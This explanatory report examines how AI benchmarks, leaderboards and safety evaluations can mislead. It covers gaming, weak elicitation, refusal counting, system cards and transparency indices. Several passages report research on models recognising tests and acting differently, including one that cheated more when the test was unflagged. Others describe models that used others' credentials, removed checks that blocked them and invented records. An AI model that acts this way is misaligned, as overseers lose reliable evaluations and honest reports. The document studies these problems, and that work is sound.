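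The calculation favours a developer that cheats, because it assumes that a model gets a perfect score on any dataset its developer trains on and loses nothing elsewhere. It also assumes that rivals do nothing, so it shows how easily one developer could upset a ranking, but not what happens when all of them try.

One weakness of mean win rate is that its results depend on which models are in the comparison. HELM, the Stanford project whose MMLU results the study used, chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025 partly for this reason. A rule that resists one kind of manipulation may also make another easier. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examined rankings based on people's votes. The usual method for producing these rankings shares known weaknesses with a points system that orders models just as mean win rate does. Using past votes from LMArena, the paper found that dishonest voting,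 adding well-chosen models and choosing the prompts could each move a model substantially with little effort. The main results assume that the attacker can tell which anonymous model is which, and nobody tried the attacks on the live site.

### Looking for gaming in published scores

Theory shows that rankings could break down, but not that they have. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide one way to look. (This is a different Ho from the one who studied restaurants.) They gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single equation to all of them:

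score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0 and 100 per cent. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent.

One number per model predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation. If each developer had lifted its models on a few favourite benchmarks and nowhere else, the fit would be worse. The misses are informative too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers aim at different things.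 It could reflect practice for the test or real strength in coding. (Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, paid for the work and employs two of the five authors.)

The estimates of C also agree with METR's time horizons, which come from a different kind of test. In a check on models held back from the fit, C explained 85 per cent of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62 per cent for the median of 18 individual benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified predicted them less accurately than guessing the average. This supports judging models on many benchmarks at once, but it is weaker evidence for the order of the top models. Newer models do better on nearly everything, so two measures can agree closely over several years and still rank models released in the same month differently.

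A more direct check would compare the benchmarks that a developer advertises with the rest. If the developer practises for the ones it advertises, or publishes only its good results, its models should beat the equation's predictions by more on those. A permutation test is a common way to judge such a comparison. Suppose a developer advertises 8 of 38 benchmarks, and its models beat the predictions by 3 points more on those than on the other 30. The researcher shuffles the labels so that a random 8 count as advertised, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. If more than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a difference of at least 3 points, researchers usually call the result not significant.

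With so few benchmarks, chance can produce large differences. Suppose, for illustration, that the misses typically vary by 6 points from one benchmark to another. A real advantage of 3 points would then reach significance only about one time in four, and the advantage would have to be nearly 7 points to reach it four times in five. Gaps between leading models are often smaller than 7 points, so a test of this size could easily fail to detect an effect large enough to change which model ranks first.

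Any test based on misses from this equation also detects only uneven gaming. If every developer gains 10 points on a benchmark through practice, D falls as if the benchmark were easier, and the order of the models is unaffected. If one developer inflates its scores on all benchmarks equally, its models get a higher C, which can rank them too high.

### Why the leading models are getting closer

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied data from LM Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, but kept some of their particular strengths. The top of the rankings became more crowded, while people spread their use over more developers.

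Raman and colleagues explain this with a model of competition in which no developer games the leaderboard. Developers spend money on real capabilities, such as mathematics or coding, to win more comparisons. Each further improvement costs more than the last, so a developer that is behind can catch up cheaply. The developers' models can still differ. In one example, two developers are each four times as productive in a different skill, and the market can settle with each investing only in that skill.

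Honest investment can therefore produce narrowing gaps, and so could practising for the test, which also brings diminishing gains. Luck would contribute too, because a developer whose rating in one category is low partly by chance will probably do better there next time without any special effort. Narrowing gaps are evidence about competition, but they do not help distinguish between these explanations.

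Small gaps between the leading models make their ranking more fragile, whatever the cause of the gaps. When the models are a few points apart, a little practice or a lucky choice of private variant is enough to change their order, and the reasoning of Chen and colleagues implies that more developers will find it worthwhile to try.

### Does a private test restore the order?

Keeping the questions private seems an obvious answer, because nobody can memorise questions they have not seen. A private set should restore the true order if developers gained unequally from the public questions, and lower the scores without changing the order if they gained equally.

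Even a private test can become less reliable if a developer submits many versions, because each score reveals something about the hidden questions. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a partial remedy called the Ladder, which announces a new score only when it clearly beats the same competitor's previous best, so competitors learn much less from small random differences.

A private test may also measure a slightly different mix of skills from the public one it replaces. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores the consequences in a computer simulation. Six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, while investors, a regulator and the press react to events. Each developer's model has six capabilities, including reasoning, coding, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these capabilities plus random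 error. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted sum of them, but with weights that reflect what customers need. Language models make the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules do so in others.

Dave and colleagues compared a world where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all were private. In the runs with language models, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten benchmarks and widened on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap widened on the same three in all ten repeated runs. With fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine.

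Making the Clinical Reasoning benchmark private can make things worse, because it can raise a model's score without improving the model. The public version gives most of its weight to knowledge, but developers have invested more in reasoning because the benchmarks as a group reward it. The private version gives more weight to reasoning and less to knowledge. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning, and the weights change from 65 per cent knowledge and 35 per cent reasoning to 50 per cent each. The model's overall score rises from 0.57 to 0.60, but its customers are no happier.

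When Dave and colleagues made the benchmarks private but left the weights alone, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs. In this simulation, then, the pattern came almost entirely from changing the weights rather than from secrecy itself. This follows from the design, which represents leaked questions, practice for the test and differences in the private questions as a single change in weights. The simulation therefore cannot show how much it helps to stop models from memorising answers.

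The count of three also depends on other choices. Dave and colleagues set the benchmarks' weights and the customers' needs themselves. When they counted only customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks moved from one group to the other. When they put a test of specialist knowledge among the opening benchmarks, the gap between score and satisfaction no longer widened for Clinical and Legal Reasoning in the runs with fixed rules. They describe the results as hypotheses and make no prediction about any real market. That gap is their main measure, so the simulation is more about inflated scores than about the order of the models.

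An organiser with both public and private questions could test whether rankings survive optimisation by running the same real models on both sets, under the same conditions, and comparing the rankings as well as the average scores. If the rankings differed, the organiser would need to check whether the private questions required different skills before attributing the difference to memorisation of the public ones.

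## Why can a safety test look reassuring when a system is not safe?

Developers want a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, and they can get one by putting little effort into the test. A weak prompt or a broken tool makes the model look harmless.

Mistakes also tend to last longer in a safety test than in a coding test. A fault that lowers a coding score costs the developer sales, so somebody will look for it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which lists faults its team found in their own testing software, notes that a broken safety evaluation reports by default that no attack succeeded, and that this result gives nobody a reason to look for the bug.

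Customers rarely correct a misleading safety result, because protection against misuse is a credence quality, meaning one that buyers cannot easily judge even after using the product. Serious misuse is rare and mostly hurts people other than the buyer, and a person who got help with a weapon has no reason to complain.

A model can also become less safe as it becomes more capable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one might judge GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2, because GPT-5 can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

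### What a thousand clean trials can rule out

Suppose a model fails dangerously in a share p of its uses, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

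| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be zero. But a model with a fairly serious fault is also likely to get through a test without failing. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 trials will find no failures about nine times in ten, yet a billion uses will produce about 100,000 failures.

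The upper bound on the failure rate holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers often write a few dozen requests and reword each one many times. If 1,000 trials consist of 50 requests in 20 versions each, and the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the trials provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 6 per cent.

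Gaps in coverage do more damage, because extra trials of the same kind don't close them. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are in a language that nobody tested, and the model fails on a tenth of those. It will fail a million times in a billion requests, however many English tests it passes.

Attackers also don't behave like a random sample of users. Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

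### Elicitation

A model that fails at a dangerous task may still succeed on another attempt, and one success is enough to prove that it can do the task. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably record that it can't do the task. A tester who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

Prompts matter as well as repetition, and prompts that work well on one model may work poorly on another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell records of tests from records of real use. An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing scores 0.5.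 The fixed questions understated models' scores by up to 0.08, though for GPT-5.4 they worked about as well as the tailored ones.

A developer that reuses last year's prompts on a new model may unintentionally report an ability as weaker than it is. A more extensive search can uncover much more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI gave auditing programs a large computing budget to look for bad behaviour, and the programs found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records without telling the user.

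### With or without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. Testers can run a model without these safeguards to see what it could do if they failed, or with them to see how well they work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report both results. To illustrate this, they asked four models about hazardous chemistry in terms mild enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make.

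| Model | Correct answers to the mild questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro in the last column, though it could give an attacker far more useful information if its safeguards failed. o1 and GPT-4o look alike in the middle column, so a reader needs the last column to tell them apart. The argument for reporting both numbers doesn't depend on these figures, which have limits. The models are now old, the middle column is a proxy because FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, and knowing chemistry isn't enough to make a weapon.

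How a developer releases a model determines whether its test result with safeguards or without them matters more. If anyone can download the model, anyone can also remove its safeguards, so the result without them is the better guide. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the gap between open models with and without safeguards is growing.

### Where to put the threshold

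Developers usually compare a test score with a threshold and promise stronger precautions if the score exceeds it. Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance, and called both arbitrary. With the knowledge threshold at 60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts as less capable. At 50 it counts as more capable, along with the two OpenAI models, and at 80 all four models fall below the threshold and pass. Anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore choose which models pass.

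A developer that does not state the threshold for a safety test has more room to decide that a model has not crossed it. In one exercise from Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of experts planned biological work with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with the earlier Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's second biological threshold. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have crossed it.

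Fixing the pass threshold in advance is one remedy, but it can fail. Developers set thresholds before anyone knows how a new test will work in practice, so they may later have an honest reason to move them. Outsiders will struggle to tell that reason from an excuse. They have some grounds for suspicion, since Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that found the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments.

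### How to count refusals

A model that refuses everything will look perfectly safe on a test made up only of harmful requests. Testers also need harmless requests, and a normal refusal rate to compare with. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* gives the example of a model that refuses 99 per cent of harmless requests written in code, which is a serious problem if it refuses 10 per cent of the same requests in plain text but unremarkable if it refuses 95 per cent. The paper's automatic judge, which was supposed to detect successful attacks, had a related fault. It reported successful attacks in 61 to 70 per cent of replies to harmless requests, because in effect it counted every reply that wasn't a refusal.

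Some published metrics reward a model for warning too often. On R-Judge, models read records of what an AI agent did and label them safe or unsafe. The headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. Here π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that five of 21 real models scored lower than this.

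Replies that make no sense raise a similar problem. Another test in that study, InjecAgent, measures whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted. The share of usable replies on it ranged from 38.7 to 100 per cent. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are usable and the attack succeeds in 10 of them. Testers would report that the model resists 75 per cent of attacks if they ignore the other 60 replies, 90 per cent if they count those as safe, and 30 per cent if they count them as successful attacks.

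### When outside testers get a different answer

An outside evaluator can find more danger than the developer did by trying harder. It can also find less, because it has less computing power or a weaker version of the model. For example, on the math benchmark FrontierMath, Epoch AI got a much lower score from the public version of o3 than OpenAI had announced. If the test had measured dangerous knowledge, Epoch AI's lower score would have made the model look safer than it was.

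METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this kind of risk, and thezvi considers that decision impossible to reconcile with METR's estimate. The decision and the estimate do not quite conflict, because the estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi describes that model as reasonably close in capability.

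Outside evaluators sometimes confirm a developer's view. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with one of its risk assessments. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of incidents that occurred during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Safetywashing

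A developer can also publish an accurate safety score that mostly measures general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They tested how easily this could happen:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on a common scale.
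2. They calculated the weighted sum of these scores that captured most of the differences between models. This single number, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100 per cent means identical rankings, and −100 per cent means opposite ones. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent, and Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40 per cent low.

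| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday cases | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31% |
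| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer that trained a larger model could expect better scores on the first three without doing any safety work, and worse scores on the last two.

The choice of formula alone can make a safety test look reassuring. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent confidence, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second because it also rewards accuracy. Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent, compared with 20.1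 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If bigger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But a high score doesn't support the developer's claim to have done something special for safety. The sample also ranged from very small models to large ones, so capability dominates the ranking more than it might among a few leading models of similar strength.

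Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests with the same label, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour more capable models did worse. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is a good reason to publish both rates.

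Desai and colleagues also examined the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of bias. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests, yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they launch a commercial model.

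Even a safety score that doesn't depend on capability may not measure safety in general. Wang, Han and colleagues ran three agent-safety tests on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which scores how little of a harmful task an agent completes, but it wrongly labelled 96 per cent of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a small model may look safe because it is incompetent. But incompetence can't fully explain Llama's score of 0.89, because Mistral-Nemo was slightly worse at science questions and scored only 0.35.

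### Models that recognise the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but language models have picked up a similar ability in training. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They measure it in several ways, and the figures are easy to confuse.

- *Whether a model can tell when asked.* The 12 models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest did best.
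- *Whether it mentions a test unprompted.* Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training.
- *Whether the recognition changes what it does.* This is the figure a reader of a safety score needs, and developers report it least.

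Counting how often a model discloses that it is being tested can badly understate how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the British government's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

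Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it believes it is being tested, and in 10 per cent otherwise. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real uses for tests, it will misbehave in 2.8 per cent of tests, which is the published figure, and in 9.1 per cent of real uses. Running more tests will only measure the 2.8 per cent more precisely. The two rates would be equal if recognising tests made no difference to the model's behaviour.

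Anthropic used tools that read the internal states of Mythos 5.2, and a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit records, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no indication of whether awareness made these choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't adjust the safety results and can only trust them less. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

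The usual worry is that models behave better under test, and some evidence supports it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside tester peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative.

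Other effects are small. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared how models continued their reasoning with and without a sentence noting that they were being tested. In the closest comparison, a sentence about a safety test raised the refusal rate by 3.9 percentage points, and one about a capability test made no significant difference.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae describes a study in which OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. Models that guessed the purpose of the test succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, but those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.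 The test and real cases matched only roughly, but the study is a good reason not to assume that models always look better when they recognise a test.

### Does it pay to overstate the danger?

A developer may also want its model to sound dangerous. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which attracts customers and investors, and the danger justifies restricting access. If a developer's admission of danger helps to sell the product, it needs more checking than the theory of inspection implied, because the theory relied on such admissions being awkward to make.

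Developers have mixed motives for restricting access. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners and sold Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to the public. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi notes that Fable 5's restrictions also hinder rivals who want to use it for advanced machine-learning work. Those restrictions protect Anthropic's business whether or not the model is dangerous, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic exaggerated a test result.

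If the company had wanted to exaggerate the danger of Mythos 5.2, it would hardly have announced that the model fell short of two thresholds, one of which a critic thought it had crossed. Crossing a threshold can oblige a developer to pay for more precautions, but making an alarming launch announcement does not. I therefore expect exaggeration mostly in announcements and understatement mostly in formal risk ratings, though nobody seems to have compared the two systematically.

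Exaggeration would be hard to prove. Outsiders would have to get weaker results repeatedly, using the same version of the model and putting at least as much effort into elicitation. A developer that restricts access to a model, citing its danger, also decides who can run these tests.

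## What do AI developers publish about safety, and what do they leave out?

Few outsiders can repeat a developer's dangerous-capability tests, so most readers learn about a model's dangers from its system card. Reviewers of system cards complain more about missing explanations than about false figures.

### Three system cards from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, the day the company began releasing the model. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself, including these:

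- *Harmful requests.* OpenAI used difficult cases based on real conversations and counted the replies that its own policies allow. Astra did at least about as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.
- *Jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals. In one test, attacking programs could adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt in a series.
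- *Instructions planted by attackers* in material the model reads. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for attacking AI systems, worked with OpenAI on further tests.
- *Misbehaviour at work.* In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

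OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities. It released the model with extra protections.

The choice of test cases exaggerates some of the improvement over older models. OpenAI used attacking programs to write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that would defeat earlier models, and acknowledges that those models score lower as a result. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random tenth of requests, independently of each other. On a test containing only requests that defeated the first model, the first would score 0 per cent and the second 90 per cent. Results from the adaptive attackers are better evidence, because those attackers probe each model afresh and OpenAI kept them out of Astra's training.

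Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, opens with tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework. In the *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Opus 4.8, these tests covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released publicly.

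Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model's known limitations, safeguards and safety performance. The company's model cards only summarise the safety results, which appear in full in separate safety reports. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, Google DeepMind found that the model had reached its alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the more serious critical level. The company involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", but thezvi complained that it had not named the outside testers of an earlier Gemini release. Readers can't ask unnamed testers whether they agree with the summary.

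Cards also differ in length. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. But even a long card may not explain how the developer drew its conclusion from its test results.

### From a test result to a risk claim

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests a useful way to judge a card. An outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the risk that remains. For Opus 5, Anthropic's reasoning about alignment risk, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, goes roughly as follows:

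1. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 and rated its alignment risk as very low.
2. It tested Opus 5 and found it no more capable overall than Fable 5.
3. It looked for new alignment problems in Opus 5 and found none that concerned it.
4. If all of this is right, Opus 5 should be about as safe as Fable 5.

This is a reasonable argument because a team that tests two models in the same way will make many of the same mistakes on both, so weak elicitation distorts the comparison less than it distorts either model's result.

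The reader still has to take Anthropic's word at each step. "Very low" is a judgement, and so is the decision that nothing new was concerning. The word "overall" could hide a dangerous exception. If a new model is 5 points worse than the old one in nine areas and 20 points better at breaking into computers, its average across the ten areas is 2.5 points lower even though it is more dangerous.

An error in the first rating also carries over to every model whose rating depends on it. Less than six weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk to "low". A verbal scale can hide smaller changes too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Several such increases could occur before the label changed.

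### What the test reports leave out

The most careful review of test reporting covers only chemical and biological risks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked the reporting of each benchmark against STREAM, a checklist they had helped write. For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion. All three then settled the disagreements and gave the companies a chance to object.

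At least one report gave some of the required information for 16 of the 23 criteria, and all of it for eight. These totals make the industry look better than it is, because they take the best example of each criterion from any report. On individual benchmarks, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for the Opus 4 report was 11 of 23, and the best for the Gemini report was 5 of 19.

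No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described the elicitation, or stated concretely which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct option. A reader of that report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later required models to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Scores on the easier version may have been near their ceiling, which would have hidden the improvement. This was hardly deception, since OpenAI had disclosed which version it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

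Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts took a harder version of one test. Learning that a model is as good as an expert would probably lead to different decisions about safeguards than learning only that it is better than its predecessor.

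Stein-Perlman (2025) made a stronger criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on his blog, AI Lab Watch. He argued that developers' results often look alarming and that developers don't explain why those results indicate safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic said in one report that a set of biology tests had become too easy to rule out danger, but it didn't repeat this warning in its next report, on Claude 4.

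He also gave what he called cherry-picked examples of weak elicitation. In one, Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

One reader replied that such tests leave out long tasks and learning from experience, so even a high score is poor evidence that a model could help with a real attack. That is plausible and could justify high thresholds, but it doesn't justify the reports' omissions. If a high score shows little about danger, a developer whose model gets one needs other evidence that the model is safe, and should describe it.

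Both reviews cover models from early 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The safety argument has also changed since then. OpenAI concedes that Astra has the dangerous capability and relies on its safeguards, so readers now mainly need evidence about the safeguards. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other protections that it uses with customers. The results therefore understate the total protection, and readers can't tell from them by how much.

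### When raters score publication

Reviewers who want to compare many companies usually count disclosures. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists which of nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsibility benchmarks developers reported for seven leading models. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible results for capability but only five of 63 for safety and responsibility, and three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

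Stanford HAI cautions that developers also run internal tests but rarely report them in a form that outsiders can compare. An empty cell may therefore mean that the developer used a different test. A tick may also be weaker evidence than it seems. One of the nine benchmarks is BBQ, and Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy scores are closer to a measure of reasoning than of bias. The table is good evidence that developers have agreed on how to compare models' abilities but not their safety.

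*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclosed, from training data to the effects of a model's use. The researchers are mostly academics and regard transparency as a public good. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

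The fall is partly an effect of the method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But the new companies don't explain all of the fall, because most of the companies scored in both years did worse in the second. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37. These drops may reflect the stricter indicators, real secrecy or less cooperation. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, often with new information, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to gather the facts about six companies themselves. Some of the secrecy is real, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

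This index measures openness and doesn't claim to measure safety. For example, in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, companies earn one point for naming their web crawler and explaining whether and how it respects websites' requests to stay out. As this is worded, a company could earn the point by admitting that its crawler ignores those requests. IBM's score of 95 shows that IBM is open, and shouldn't be read as a safety score. The most relevant finding for benchmark readers is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

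The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) claims to grade safety. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and a panel of seven experts graded each company in six areas, using their own weights. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
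|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grade for information sharing, which raises their overall grades but doesn't determine their order. Converting the letter grades to numbers and averaging the other five areas equally gives Anthropic about 2.4, OpenAI 2.0 and Google DeepMind 1.8. The panel also relied heavily on public documents and a survey, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would look careless.

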